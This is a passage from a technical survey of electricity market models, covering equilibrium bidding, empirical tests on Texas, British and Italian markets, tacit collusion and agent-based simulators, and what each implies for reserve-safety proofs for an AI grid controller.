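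An AI controller needs reductions in output when wind generation rises or demand drops suddenly, and the model did worst on these reductions. The estimates left out some costs of reducing output, such as wear on the plant and charges for unused gas. Niu's earlier study of the same market, which used linear curves and fixed contracts, had the same weakness. According to Sioshansi and Oren, its modelled prices for increases were within 3.9 per cent of the real ones on average, but the real prices for reductions were twice the modelled ones.

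Sioshansi and Oren then tested for a full equilibrium, in which each firm's curve is the best reply to the other firms' modeled curves. They report that the model describes the large firms' offers of extra output relatively well. But they modeled only the three largest firms' curves, held all other firms to their actual offers, and left out offers to reduce output. They also set each firm's capacity to the amount it offered in that hour, arguing that a firm has no reason to withhold power that it can price out of the market. The test therefore omits any plant that a firm kept out of the auction, and a proof about reserves must account for such plants.

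### Germany

Willems, Rumiantseva and Weigt (2009) compared the two main theories, supply function equilibrium and Cournot, using German data. According to Holmberg and Newbery, the supply function model reproduced the markups once the level of contracts was calibrated, and the Cournot model fitted about equally well with a higher level of contracts.

The five-firm example shows why this can happen. When the demand level is 15,000, the highest supply function curve gives a price of $35 without any contracts. Cournot firms would produce the same price and output if each had sold about 1,780 MW forward. An analyst who saw only such hours could not tell the two models apart. But if demand rises to 20,000 and contracts stay the same, the supply function model predicts $58 and the Cournot model about $43. Data from peak hours would help distinguish them, provided that contracts had not changed.

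### Which equilibrium a proof may assume

For some specifications, the choice of equilibrium doesn't matter. If the firms are identical and demand is fixed, each produces the same share in every symmetric equilibrium, whether the price is $30 or $250, so the power flows are the same too. The flows can differ if imports respond to price, as in the 2,833 MW example, or if the firms differ. Anderson and Hu, whose method Sioshansi and Oren used, proved that under certain conditions the equilibria form an ordered family, from the curves that offer least at each price to those that offer most. A verifier might then need to check only the two ends if the danger only rises or only falls along the family, but the load on a particular line may do both.

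Holmberg and Newbery explain that in a one-off equilibrium with a high price cap, a firm always does better to offer its last plant at the cap than to leave it out. Every equilibrium in the model then has the same amount of power on offer, so a proof about reserves that relied on the model could ignore which equilibrium occurs. But some generators in England and Wales gained by withdrawing plants, because the market paid extra when capacity was scarce and the withdrawals made it look scarcer. The rules had to change so that a withdrawn plant affected the payment only after eight days. The model also leaves out start-up costs, which are a common reason for leaving a plant off.

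Where the choice of equilibrium matters, many analysts would pick the one that best fits past prices. This is reasonable for forecasting next month's average price under the same rules, since firms that meet every day probably settle into habits. It's much less reliable for tight hours. Suppose the five firms with the $250 cap charge $44 when half their capacity is in use, and the analyst's estimate of their $30 cost could be wrong by $3 either way. The markup grows thirteenfold between 50 and 95 per cent of capacity, so the fitted curve could give a price at 95 per cent of anywhere between $173 and $245.

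Past data are also of little use for predicting what the firms will do next. A firm can change the parts of its curve that never set the price without affecting its profit, for example to threaten a rival that undercuts it. Those parts may start to set the price if a controller calls on plants in a different order. Selecting the equilibrium by the cap is more defensible, because the rule comes from the firms' incentives and still selects an equilibrium after the cap changes, but it assumes that firms plan for a shortage they may never see. A proof that relies on either method has to account for the probability that the firms are on a different curve, which none of these tests measured.

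## How individual firms' bids compare with profit-maximising bids

To compare real offers with a solved equilibrium, an economist has to decide which equilibrium the firms are in. Studying one firm at a time avoids that decision. The economist works out which offer would have earned the firm the most against its rivals' actual offers, then compares it with the offer the firm submitted. Sioshansi and Oren used this method in part of their work on the Texas market, and two other studies of that market developed it much further.

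### The best-response test

Write S for the quantity the firm offers at price p, QC for the quantity it has already sold at a fixed price, and r for the sales it loses when the price rises by a dollar. Its best offer satisfies

p − marginal cost = (S − QC) / r

at every price. This is the Cournot condition, but with r taken from the rivals' real offers instead of from a theory about them.

Suppose a firm has a marginal cost of $30 per MWh and no contracts. It could sell 300 MW at a price of $30, and would sell 20 MW less for each dollar above that. Its profit-maximising offer is to supply 20 MW for each dollar by which the price exceeds $30.

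| Firm's offer | Price | Sales | Profit | Share of best profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at cost | $30 | 300 MW | $0 | 0% |
| 20 MW per dollar above cost | $37.50 | 150 MW | $1,125 | 100% |
| 5 MW per dollar above cost | $42 | 60 MW | $720 | 64% |
| 1 MW per dollar above cost | $44.29 | 14 MW | $204 | 18% |

Economists call the last two offers too steep, because their graphs of price against quantity rise too sharply. A firm earns nothing if it offers everything at cost or stays out of the market, so we need the quantities to tell whether a firm with a low profit share sold too much or too little.

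As in a supply function equilibrium, the same bid curve is best at every level of demand, provided that surprises shift residual demand sideways without changing its slope.

Testing whether a firm's bids maximise profit requires its rivals' offers, its costs and its contracts, but firms rarely publish their contracts. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, inferred the contracts from the firms' offers. Because a firm gains from a higher price only on its net position, its offer curve should cross its cost curve at the quantity it has already sold under contract. This method requires only that firms know whether they are net buyers or net sellers, which traders in Texas confirmed in interviews. A weakness is that the contracts are estimated from the same offers being tested.

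### Texas firms and the profit they missed

Hortaçsu and Puller studied 35 firms in the Texas balancing market from September 2001 to January 2003. They used the interval from 6:00 to 6:15 p.m. on weekdays, when the plants running could easily change their output, and excluded periods when the lines between zones were full. A firm scored 0 per cent if it earned no more than it would have by staying out of the balancing market, and 100 per cent if it earned as much as the profit-maximising offer would have.

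| Firm | Share of attainable profit | Average volume with best offers | Average volume traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 79% | 507 MW | 431 MW |
| City of Bryan | 45% | 56 MW | 30 MW |
| TXU | 39% | 441 MW | 133 MW |
| Calpine | 37% | 408 MW | 102 MW |
| City of San Antonio | 23% | 266 MW | 49 MW |
| Central Power and Light | 8% | 352 MW | 35 MW |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | 6% | 396 MW | 12 MW |
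| Frontera | 0% | 197 MW | 0 MW |

All but one of the 35 firms traded less than would have maximised their profits. On one evening in May 2002, Guadalupe had a unit running that could raise or lower its output at $28 per MWh. It offered to raise output only at $33 or more and to lower it only at $11 or less. The six highest-scoring firms traded in 67 per cent of the auctions and the rest in 31 per cent, though trading would have been profitable in 89 per cent.

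Hortaçsu and Puller conclude that firms with large stakes bid close to the theory. This is a fair description of Reliant, but TXU, the largest company in the market, earned less than half of its attainable profit, and Central Power and Light, with 7 per cent of the state's capacity, earned almost none. These figures cover only the small balancing market. If the firms did as well as possible on their other sales, they earned about 80 per cent of their attainable profit overall.

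*Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) re-examines why firms in the same market bid this way. Together, the two studies give good reasons to reject most of the obvious explanations.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Firms couldn't know their rivals' offers | The operator published total offers after two days. Bidding against the offers from three days earlier would have earned $1,193 an hour on average, against $1,204 with perfect knowledge |
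| Firms were avoiding risk | The best curve is the same for cautious and bold firms |
| Firms used too few price steps | Even against the best it could do with 12 fixed steps, TXU earned only 60 per cent |
| Small firms had slower plants | Small firms' plants could change output slightly faster for their size |
| Firms feared congested lines | Firms in zones that exported power also made steep offers |
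| Firms were colluding | Many small firms sold almost nothing, so the large ones would have had to pay them to stay out |

Hortaçsu and Puller attribute the gap between actual and profit-maximising bids to the cost of bidding well. One trader estimated that a simple bidding desk would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. The 2019 study casts some doubt on this explanation, because it estimates that the firms could have gained between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year. That estimate assumes every hour of the year is like the early evening, so it is probably too high, but a desk would still have paid for itself at many firms. Hortaçsu and colleagues also visited some firms in 2004. The large ones had trading floors and staff with PhDs. The people bidding for small firms were mostly plant engineers who had little time for the balancing market and did not seem to think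 in terms of residual demand.

The firms learned slowly. Their scores improved by about ten percentage points a year, and the 2019 study found that they offered essentially the same amount of capacity in the second year as in the first.

Because of the steep offers, the power traded in the balancing market cost 27 per cent more to produce than it would have if every firm had offered at cost. Hortaçsu and Puller attribute 81 per cent of the excess to the firms that stayed out of the market and 19 per cent to the market power of the six that bid strategically. They had complete data for only 62 of 220 evenings, mostly from the market's first six months.

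### A model with several levels of reasoning

Hortaçsu and colleagues then modelled the steep offers with a cognitive hierarchy, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong developed in 2004 to explain how people play games in laboratories. In this model, each firm makes its best reply to beliefs about its rivals that may be wrong, whereas in a Nash equilibrium those beliefs are correct. Every firm above the lowest level assumes that its rivals think less far ahead than it does.

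A level-0 firm doesn't think about its rivals. In the Texas version, it meets its contracts and offers nothing more at any plausible price. A level-1 firm believes all its rivals are at level 0. A level-2 firm believes they are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on up to level 20. The proportions in the mixture follow a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, τ, that is higher for firms that are likely to reason further.

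Suppose three firms each have a constant marginal cost and no contracts, and small suppliers outside the model offer 20 MW more for each extra dollar. A level-1 firm believes that its two rivals won't react to the price, so it takes r to be 20 and offers 20 MW per dollar above cost. If τ is 1 for its rivals, a level-2 firm believes that each is equally likely to offer 0 or 20 MW more for each extra dollar. Together they add an average of 20 to r, so the firm offers 40 MW per dollar above cost. Firms that underestimate their rivals therefore make steeper offers than would maximise their profit.

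The economist can work out each level's offer in turn and always gets a single answer, which isn't guaranteed when searching for a Nash equilibrium. That answer depends on an assumption about how level-0 firms behave. Hortaçsu and colleagues chose their assumption because many small firms in Texas bid that way, and they report that the alternatives, such as offering at cost, fit the data worse.

They applied the model to 12 firms with 66 per cent of the capacity, using 99 evenings between August 2002 and January 2003, and chose the relationship between firm size and τ that brought the predicted offers closest to the real ones. Larger firms had higher levels. The smallest firm, about a ninth the size of the largest, had roughly a 50 per cent chance of being at level 0 and a 35 per cent chance of being at level 1.

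Firms whose power traders had a degree in economics, business or finance also had higher levels, and including education in the model cut the estimated effect of size by about four-fifths. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 12 firms and the managers were identified from LinkedIn and similar sources.

Hortaçsu and colleagues studied how firms responded when a nuclear outage in October and November 2002 removed about 2,300 MW and left them with less competition. The three largest firms offered between 19 and 48 MW less for each extra dollar in price, depending on the statistical method. The three smallest did not change their offers in response to the outage, though they responded to changes in their own costs. This is worrying for a grid operator, because the offers of the firms with the most power to sell became less responsive to price just when a large plant had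 failed.

Hortaçsu and colleagues also estimated the model without the outage period and used it to predict each firm's profits during the outage. The predictions explained 56 per cent of the variation in actual profits, compared with 25 per cent for a model in which every firm makes the best reply to its rivals' real offers. This is one of the few out-of-sample tests of any bidding model, and it clearly favours the cognitive hierarchy. But the predictions still relied on contracts inferred from each firm's real offer on the evening being predicted, and on the real offers of firms outside the hierarchy. The benchmark was a best reply to known offers because nobody had solved for a Nash equilibrium. The model may also predict profits well without predicting megawatts well.

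In simulations, raising the bidding skill of the six smallest firms to that of a median firm cut production costs by 7 per cent when the operator needed more power and by 18 per cent when it needed less. A merger in which the largest firm took over the smallest firm's bidding cut costs by about 3 per cent when more power was needed. If the largest firm took over a median firm's bidding instead, costs rose by 10 per cent, because the extra market power outweighed the better bidding.

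### Spare capacity that small firms never offer

Nearly every model so far assumes that the competitive fringe offers all its power at cost. Evidence from Texas suggests that this assumption can dangerously overstate how much the fringe offers. In one auction that Hortaçsu and colleagues present as typical, a small firm offered only 35 MW of the almost 400 MW available from plants that were already running.

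Suppose the owners of the old oil plants in the two-firm market behaved like this and offered 26 MW of their 300 MW. Even if both large firms offered all their capacity, spare capacity would be 176 MW, below the required 200 MW. If Firm A also left out one unit, the system would be 24 MW short of demand. A proof that assumed the oil plants would offer at cost would give 450 MW and 250 MW of spare capacity in these two cases. The oil plants' owners gain nothing by holding back, so a more accurate model of their profits wouldn't correct the error.

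Hortaçsu and colleagues also found that each firm's habits were very persistent, so a model that was wrong about a firm one evening would usually be wrong about it the next, and its errors wouldn't average out. This persistence also makes the problem easier to handle, because a modeller can count only the power that each small firm has regularly offered. If a firm later hires a trading company and offers more, the model will have underestimated reserves, which is safe, but the extra power could still overload some lines.

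The example is harsher than many real markets. Texas firms had sold most of their power before the balancing auction, and small firms may bid more carefully in a day-ahead market where most of their income is at stake. An operator with the legal authority can also order a running plant to raise its output quickly, but an AI controller that can use only the power firms offer can't.

The best-response test is also hard to apply to batteries, which now provide much of the fast reserve on some grids. A gas plant's marginal cost depends mostly on the gas price, but a battery's depends on what its owner expects to earn by selling the stored energy later. Hydroelectric reservoirs pose the same problem, and Hortaçsu and colleagues left out the few Texas firms that owned any. An outsider who sees a battery held back at 5 p.m. can't easily tell whether its owner is careless, withholding, or expecting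 a higher price at 7 p.m.

### How long a new market takes to settle

Firms may need time to adjust their offers to a new grid controller. *Just Starting Out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2018) follows firms adjusting to a new pricing rule in the British market for frequency response, in which power stations stand ready to change output within seconds when the grid's frequency moves. Before November 2005, stations had to provide the service at a fixed price. After that, each generating unit submitted a price every month and received that price when the operator, National Grid, used the unit. National Grid had opposed the change because regulation fixed its demand and it expected firms to exploit this.

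| Period | Average price per MWh | Units changing their price each month | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to February 2007 | Rose from £3.10 to £7.20 | 4 in 10 | £1 to £3 |
| March 2007 to May 2009 | Fell to £4.80 | 3 in 10 | About £1 |
| June 2009 to October 2011 | Between £4.30 and £5.10 | 3 in 10 | About £0.50 |

Supply and demand were stable until mid-2009, so Doraszelski and colleagues attribute the earlier changes to learning. Some firms experimented, some copied others, and some did nothing for months. Drax, which earned more than a fifth of the revenue, hired a trader for this market in 2006, and its income more than tripled within a year. Its head of energy management later said of the early bids that "to some extent it was guess work". Prices began to fall when two rivals that had priced themselves out of the market cut their bids sharply and took business from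 Drax. Drax raised its price again for two months at the end of 2007, but gave up when no other firm followed.

The market took three and a half to four years to settle at prices consistent with a Nash equilibrium. Doraszelski and colleagues compared several models of how it got there. In fictitious play, a firm expects its rivals to do what they have done in the past. In adaptive learning, it estimates how strongly customers react to price and updates the estimate as new data arrive. In the middle period, the best model combined the two, gave more weight to rivals' recent prices, and predicted bids noticeably better than the equilibrium model. In the last period, the equilibrium model did about as well as the best learning models, but this is limited evidence for it because the cost estimates assume that firms were bidding fairly sensibly by then. None of the models could explain the first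 16 months.

Those 16 months matter most for a safety proof because they most closely resemble the period after a new controller starts work. The small Texas firms still bid poorly after more than a year of hourly auctions, which give firms far more practice than monthly ones. If engineers updated a controller every few months, firms might never reach an equilibrium. In NBER's *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*, Pakes writes that a realistic model of how firms react to a change might show which of several equilibria they are likely to reach.

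### Repeated play and tacit collusion

The firms in these studies mostly lost money by bidding badly, but large firms can also hold back power because doing so raises their joint profits. Sweeting's *Market Power in the England and Wales Wholesale Electricity Market 1995-2000* applies the best-response test to the two largest generators there and finds that from the beginning of 1997, either could have earned more by producing more. Contrary to what standard models predict, market power had increased even though the market had become less concentrated. The working-paper version, *Market power in the England and Wales wholesale electricity market, 1995-2000*, finds that both firms' behaviour in 1995 and 1996 was consistent with a Nash equilibrium if they had sold most of their output forward. Their behaviour changed in late 1996, and one of Sweeting's two explanations is tacit collusion, in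 which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

Tacit collusion is possible because the same firms bid against each other every day. The five firms with costs of $30 that face a residual demand of 20,000 − 100P each earn about $80,300 an hour at the Cournot price of $58. If each cuts its output from 2,833 MW to 1,700 MW, the price rises to $115 and each earns $144,500. A firm that deviates maximises its profit by producing 5,100 MW, which lowers the price to $81 and earns it $260,100. But if the others respond by returning to Cournot output for good, the firm earns about $64,200 less in every later round than it would have by colluding, so within two rounds it loses more than the $115,600 it gained.

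No firm will therefore deviate if it values the next round's profit at 65 per cent or more of this round's, as any firm that bids daily does. By the same reasoning, every price between $58 and $115 is an equilibrium outcome of the repeated game, as are many unequal divisions of output. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem. It gives no reason to expect one of these outcomes rather than another.

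To collude, firms also need to notice when one of them cheats, which is harder if they can see prices but not each other's output. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that a low price might then start a price war even if nobody had cheated, because firms can't tell cheating from weak demand. Natalia Fabra and Juan Toro (2005) found a similar pattern in Spain, where prices moved between two distinct levels that costs and demand did not explain. Ilias and Reynolds note that the conditions that made it profitable for a single seller in California to withhold power could also have helped sellers collude, so a high price is weak evidence of either.

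The size of the range is the main difficulty for a safety proof. The five firms together produce 14,167 MW at the Cournot price and 8,500 MW at $115, and importers and small plants would have to supply the 5,667 MW difference. A proof that assumes each firm maximises its profit one hour at a time excludes every outcome below 14,167 MW, but the two English generators had apparently stopped maximising profit that way within seven years of their market's opening.

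## Agent-based simulators with simple bidding rules

Equilibrium models describe the bids firms settle on but not how they reach them. An agent-based simulator models that process. The modeller writes a program in which each firm follows a rule for choosing its offers, runs it for thousands of simulated days, and records the resulting prices and output. The rules can be crude, so the modeller can include firms that bid badly, like the small ones in Texas.

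### One simulated day

In the same two-firm market, the program starts each day by picking an offer for each firm. It ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive, accepts them until they cover the 1,050 MW of demand, and sets the price. It then works out each firm's profit and uses it to change how likely the firm is to make the same offer the next day.

A common rule for the last step comes from the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, who developed it in the 1990s to explain how people learn to play games in laboratories. Each possible offer has a score called a propensity, and a firm chooses an offer with a probability equal to that offer's share of the total. After a day on which the firm made one of its N possible offers and earned some profit, the scores change as follows:

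chosen offer: new propensity = (1 − φ) × old propensity + (1 − ε) × profit

every other offer: new propensity = (1 − φ) × old propensity + ε × profit / (N − 1)

The forgetting rate φ shrinks old scores, so recent days count for more. The experimentation rate ε gives some of the credit to offers the firm did not make, so the firm keeps trying them.

Suppose φ is 0.1, ε is 0.2, and a firm has a high offer and a low offer, each with a propensity of 100. The firm makes the high offer and earns £50. The high offer's propensity becomes 90 + 40 = 130 and the low offer's becomes 90 + 10 = 100. The probability of the high offer rises from 50 per cent to 130/230, or about 57 per cent.

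The size of that step depends on choices that have nothing to do with electricity:

| Change to the example | Probability of the high offer next day |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Both propensities start at 1,000 | 51% |
| The program counts profit in pence | 79% |
| Probabilities follow exp(propensity/10) | 95% |

The original rule also has a flaw that matters in power markets, which is that a firm learns nothing from pricing itself out of the market. An offer priced too high to sell earns nothing, so every propensity shrinks by the same 10 per cent and the probabilities don't change. James Nicolaisen, Valentin Petrov and Leigh Tesfatsion changed the rule in 2001 to correct this.

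### Q-learning in the two-firm market

Q-learning is the other common rule. The firm keeps an estimate of what each offer earns, and after each day it moves the estimate for the offer it made towards the profit it received:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × profit

The full version adds the value of the firm's position the next day, but many market simulators treat every day alike and omit this value. The firm usually makes the offer with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

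Suppose firms A and B each choose between running both units and leaving one out, α is 0.5, and every estimate starts at £20,000. On the first day both firms run everything. A earns £4,000 and B earns nothing, so their estimates for running everything fall to £12,000 and £10,000. On the second day both leave out a unit, because their estimates for doing so are still £20,000. A earns £16,000 and B earns £14,000. These earnings are higher than their estimates for running everything, so both firms leave out a unit every day after that.

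This is the "Both" row of the earlier table, where spare capacity is 50 MW. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, but neither firm finds out that it could earn more until it experiments. If A experiments first, it earns £32,000 and keeps running both units while B withholds. If B experiments first, it earns £28,000 and keeps running both units while A withholds. The equilibrium the simulation reaches depends on which firm happens to experiment first.

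The experimentation rate determines how long the dangerous phase lasts. If each firm tries its other option on one day in 20, the market stays at 50 MW of spare capacity for about ten days on average. At one day in 200, the average is about 100 days. A million runs of this program would give a very precise probability of breaking the 200 MW requirement, but that probability would mostly reflect the experimentation rate the modeller chose.

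*A comparison of Nash equilibria analysis and agent-based modelling for power markets* (2006) studied the same issue on a benchmark network with line limits. It related how the simulation unfolded to whether the market had one equilibrium or several and examined how sensitive the results were to the learning parameters.

### Four simulators

The best-known simulators differ mainly in how much their firms learn.

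| Simulator | Developer | How suppliers choose offers |
|---|---|---|
| AMES | Iowa State University | A variant of Roth-Erev learning over a list of possible supply curves |
| EMCAS | Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago | Rules that draw on past results, forecasts and rivals' behaviour |
| PowerACE | Research institutes in Karlsruhe | Fuel cost, adjusted for the cost of starting or stopping the plant |
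| AMIRIS | German Aerospace Center | Marginal cost, plus or minus an amount set by the modeller |

AMES calculates a separate price at each point of a transmission network, so it can show how a line at full capacity gives a nearby firm more market power. Suppliers in PowerACE may offer power below fuel cost overnight to avoid a shutdown, a strategy the Cournot simulations of 1999 could not represent. AMIRIS simulates a year of hourly trading on a laptop in under a minute.

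Other researchers have built models of single countries. *Machine learning applications for electricity market agent-based models* (2022), a systematic review, covers a modified Roth-Erev model of the Russian day-ahead market and several models that use Q-learning. Later simulators replace the table of scores with a neural network or use a language model to generate the offer.

### The forecast for Britain's 2001 reform

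An instructive test of a simulator came from England and Wales, where electricity was traded through the Pool, a compulsory daily auction with uniform pricing. In 1998 the regulator proposed replacing the Pool with direct trading between companies, in which each generator would receive the price it had agreed. Supporters expected wholesale prices to fall by around 10 per cent.

In *A Model-Based Comparison of Pool and Bilateral Market Mechanisms for Electricity Trading*, Bower and Bunn (1999) simulated the change in market rules before it happened. Each simulated generating company had the plants it owned in 1998, and demand was that of a typical winter day. They ran 750 trading days under each of four sets of rules, which combined two choices. Generators made either one offer per plant for the whole day or a separate offer for each hour, and the market paid each plant either the uniform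 price or its own offer.

Their firms knew their own results from the previous two days and nothing about anyone else. Each morning a firm worked down a list:

- If it sold less than its target share of capacity the day before, it cut all its offers by a random percentage, up to 10.
- If one of its plants sold for less than its others, it raised that plant's offer to the next highest it had made.
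- If its profit had not risen, it moved all its offers up or down at random.
- Otherwise it repeated the previous day's decision.

The target represented contracts. Bower and Bunn set it at 60 per cent for the three companies with large coal-fired fleets and at 100 per cent for nuclear and most other generators. Lowering the three companies' target raised prices, as a smaller contract position would.

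The existing Pool rules gave the lowest prices, and hourly offers with pay-as-bid settlement, the design closest to the reform, gave the highest. *Model-Based Comparisons of Pool and Bilateral Markets* (Bower and Bunn, 2000), the article version, reports the same result. Bower and Bunn gave two explanations. First, hourly offers let generators charge more at peak times, when customers have least choice. Second, under pay-as-bid, owners of nuclear and other plants that run all day had to guess the market price, whereas under uniform pricing they offered close to zero and took whatever price the coal plants set. The simulated nuclear owner's average offer was £1.65 per MWh under the Pool rules and £102.78 when the Pool paid each plant its own offer. Owners who guessed too high lost sales to the big coal companies, whose combined share of output rose from 52 to 55 per cent.

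The near-zero offers are good evidence for the model, because real nuclear generators bid that way and the model's rules did not require it. The result for pay-as-bid is less convincing. Under uniform pricing, all plants running in the same hour receive the same price, so the second rule on the list has little effect. Under pay-as-bid, it steadily raises the offers of a company's cheap plants towards the company's highest offer. An owner with one plant never benefits from the rule, and Bower and Bunn acknowledge that it favours companies with many plants. Part of the big companies' advantage may therefore come from the rule.

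### Why prices fell

The New Electricity Trading Arrangements began on 27 March 2001. By the start of 2003, wholesale prices were 40 per cent lower than when the regulator first suggested the reform. But the two largest generators had also sold many of their power stations, and new gas-fired plants had added capacity.

Evans and Green (2003), in *Why Did British Electricity Prices Fall after 1998?*, tried to separate these causes using monthly data from April 1996 to September 2002. They estimated how the share of the price above marginal cost varied with the concentration of ownership, the ratio of demand to capacity, and the reform. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, which fell from about 0.16 to 0.08, roughly equivalent to going from six equal firms to twelve.

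Markups fell sharply in October 2000, six months before the new rules took effect. The plant sales explain most of the fall if the reform could only matter once it was in force, but the reform explains most of it if it mattered from October 2000. The table shows the estimated effects on the day-ahead energy price per MWh.

| Cause | Reform counted from April 2001 | Reform counted from October 2000 |
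|---|---|---|
| Less concentrated ownership | −£6.31 | −£0.71 |
| More spare capacity | −£1.36 | −£1.08 |
| The reform | No significant effect | −£4.00 |

A new rule can affect prices before it starts if firms have been colluding tacitly, because collusion depends on future profits and can break down once firms expect it to end. Evans and Green leaned towards this explanation in 2003 because it fitted the data slightly better and Sweeting had already found signs of collusion in the late 1990s. They also mentioned another explanation, that the two big companies kept prices high while they were selling power stations and stopped when the sales ended in October 2000.

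In a later paper with the same title, Evans and Green simulated prices from April 1997 to March 2004 with a supply function model. They found that the relationship between simulated and actual prices did not change over the period. This is evidence that the plant sales caused the change in prices and that the reform had little effect.

Bower also returned to the question in *Why Did Electricity Prices Fall in England and Wales?* (2002), which studied year-on-year changes in day-ahead prices from 1990 to 2002 and attributed the fall in prices to the sale of coal plants, cheaper imported coal and excess capacity. When Bower counted only the Pool's energy price as the old price, the reform seemed to raise prices by £3.89. But the reform had also abolished a separate payment for available capacity and moved about £1 of transmission charges onto generators, who probably raised their prices to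 compensate. When Bower included the capacity payment in the old price, the reform had no significant effect.

Bower and Bunn had predicted the effect of the rules with everything else held constant. They warned in 1999 that prices might still fall because of the plant sales, and that it would then be hard to separate the two effects. The fall in prices therefore doesn't refute their forecast. But estimates of the reform's own effect range from minus £4 to plus £3.89, and the positive estimate has an explanation involving capacity payments, which their simulation left out. These estimates give little support to a forecast in which hourly pay-as-bid offers at the evening peak averaged between £223 and £359, depending on the company.

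Their simulated firms also couldn't have behaved as Evans and Green suspected in 2003. A firm that remembers two days and never looks ahead can't stop colluding because a rule will change in six months, or keep prices high to sell a power station for more.

### Tests on Italian, Austrian and German prices

Most later tests check whether a simulator can reproduce past prices. *Agent-based model of the Italian wholesale electricity market* (Rastegar, Guerci and Cincotti, 2009) compared real prices with a cost-based case and with a case in which generators learned their offers. The model matched national prices except in some hours of peak load, when supply is likely to be tightest. *Comparing system-marginal-price versus pay-as-bid auctions in a realistic electricity market scenario* (Guerci and Rastegar) found the same exception with a related model.

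*Comparison and empirical validation of optimizing and agent-based models* (Guerci and Sapio, 2011) ran a fairer test. It compared an agent-based model and a supply function equilibrium model against the same plant-level data from the Italian power exchange, and the two models were designed to differ mainly in how firms behave. Firms in the agent-based model learned with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most profitable offers, combines them and makes small random changes. The agent-based model better captured how prices changed over the day. But both models overestimated competition between the generators, which is an error in the unsafe direction for a proof about reserves. *Analysing the Impact of Rationality on the Italian Electricity Market* (Bevilacqua, Da Costa Pereira and colleagues, 2019) extended an Italian model, compared three ways of programming the firms' optimisation, and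 reported a very good fit to real data.

The AMIRIS developers publish the model's error figures. *Back-testing the agent-based model AMIRIS for the Austrian day-ahead electricity market* (Nitsch, Schimeczek and Wehrle, 2021) simulates 2019 using public data.

| Austrian day-ahead price per MWh, 2019 | Simulated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Average | €40.20 | €40.06 |
| Standard deviation | €12.88 | €13.09 |
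| Lowest | €1.20 | −€59.78 |
| Highest | €107.89 | €121.46 |

The simulated and actual prices had almost the same average and spread, but the typical hourly error (root mean square) was €12.06. Guessing the year's average price for every hour would have given an error of €13.09, the standard deviation, so the simulation was only slightly better. It produced about the right number of expensive hours but often put them at the wrong time.

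The test was also easier than real forecasting because the inputs included actual imports, exports and run-of-river output, which an operator would have to forecast. The simulation still missed the price spikes of 23 to 25 January. Nitsch and colleagues attribute this to leaving out start-up costs and strategic offers, and to how they modelled storage. In the model, a single operator ran all of Austria's pumped hydro plants to minimise the cost of the whole system, which smoothed out the price differences that real owners profit from. When the operator instead maximised its own profit, the simulation matched one April day better, but the fit over the year got worse because one company now controlled all the storage.

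*Simulating market competition of heterogeneous flexibility options* (Schimeczek, Nitsch and colleagues, 2025) simulates 18 competing storage owners. If they all acted on the same price forecast, they would all charge in the same cheap hour and make it expensive. Each simulated owner therefore works out how many times larger its competitors' past charging was than its own, and allows for the effect on the price. The correlation between simulated and actual prices was 0.85 and the average error was €5.37, compared with 0.64 and €8.06 in the Austrian test. This back-test apparently covered Germany in 2019, the setting given in a presentation by Schimeczek, Nitsch and colleagues (2026). An earlier German test had reached a correlation of 0.81.

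The 2025 test also compared the simulated power output of storage plants with their real output, which is a rare check. The correlation was 0.86, and the simulation was off by 1.02 gigawatts on average, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. An operator therefore could not rely on it to judge whether the last gigawatt of reserve would be available.

### The Illinois study

Illinois froze retail electricity rates in 1997, and the freeze was due to end in January 2007. The state's utility regulator commissioned Argonne and the University of Illinois to find out beforehand whether the transmission system could support a competitive market. For their 2006 report, they used EMCAS to simulate the state's electricity market in 2007, with simulated companies that tried different ways of withholding plants or raising their offers. They found that full transmission lines could leave parts of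 the state dependent on a few generators, and that some companies could raise prices by acting alone.

Bills did jump in January 2007, by about a quarter for customers of the utility serving Chicago and by more for many people further south. After a public outcry, the utilities and generators agreed that summer to about $1 billion of relief, and the state set up an agency to buy power for households.

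This should not be counted as a success for the simulation. The new rates came from a September 2006 auction of long-term supply contracts and replaced rates that had been held down for years. EMCAS simulated hourly wholesale prices and power flows. A proper test would compare these with the actual hourly prices and flows of 2007, allowing for differences between assumed and actual fuel prices.

### Why a good fit proves little

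Anke Weidlich and Daniel Veit surveyed the field in 2008 and named calibration, validation, and the way models represent learning among its main unsolved problems. Calibration methods have improved since then, partly with techniques from machine learning, but the basic difficulty remains.

A learning rule has several parameters that nobody can measure directly. If a modeller tries ten values each for the forgetting rate, the experimentation rate, the starting propensities and the scale of profit, the result is 10,000 versions of the same market. If their average prices are spread evenly between £30 and £90 and the real average is £60, about 1,000 versions will come within 5 per cent of it. A close fit from one chosen version is therefore very little evidence that its parameters are right.

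The versions that fit can differ in ways that matter to a grid controller. If marginal cost is £40, the average price is £60 whether firms add 50 per cent in every hour or offer at cost in nine hours out of ten and push the price to £240 in the tenth. Comparing the whole distribution of prices would distinguish these two cases, but the Austrian test shows that a model can match the distribution and still predict the wrong prices in individual hours. As the two-firm market showed, even matching the price exactly in every hour would not reveal which firms had withheld output.

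Comparing simulated offers with real ones would be a much stronger test. Few studies do this, though it is possible wherever the operator publishes offers. Bower and Bunn checked only one broad pattern, the near-zero offers. The cognitive hierarchy model of the Texas market was fitted to individual firms' offers and tested on a period left out of the fitting. None of the agent-based simulators above was tested in a comparable way.

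Another difficulty is predicting how firms behave before they settle down, and how long that takes. Bower and Bunn took their results from the last 250 of the 750 simulated days, after the firms had settled. This is sensible for comparing market rules, but the first 500 days matter more for the safety of a new controller, and the results for those days depend most on the learning parameters. A simulated day also need not correspond to a real day. Firms in the British frequency response market took three and a half to four years to settle, and nobody could have predicted that from a forgetting rate.

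### Exploring rules without forecasting

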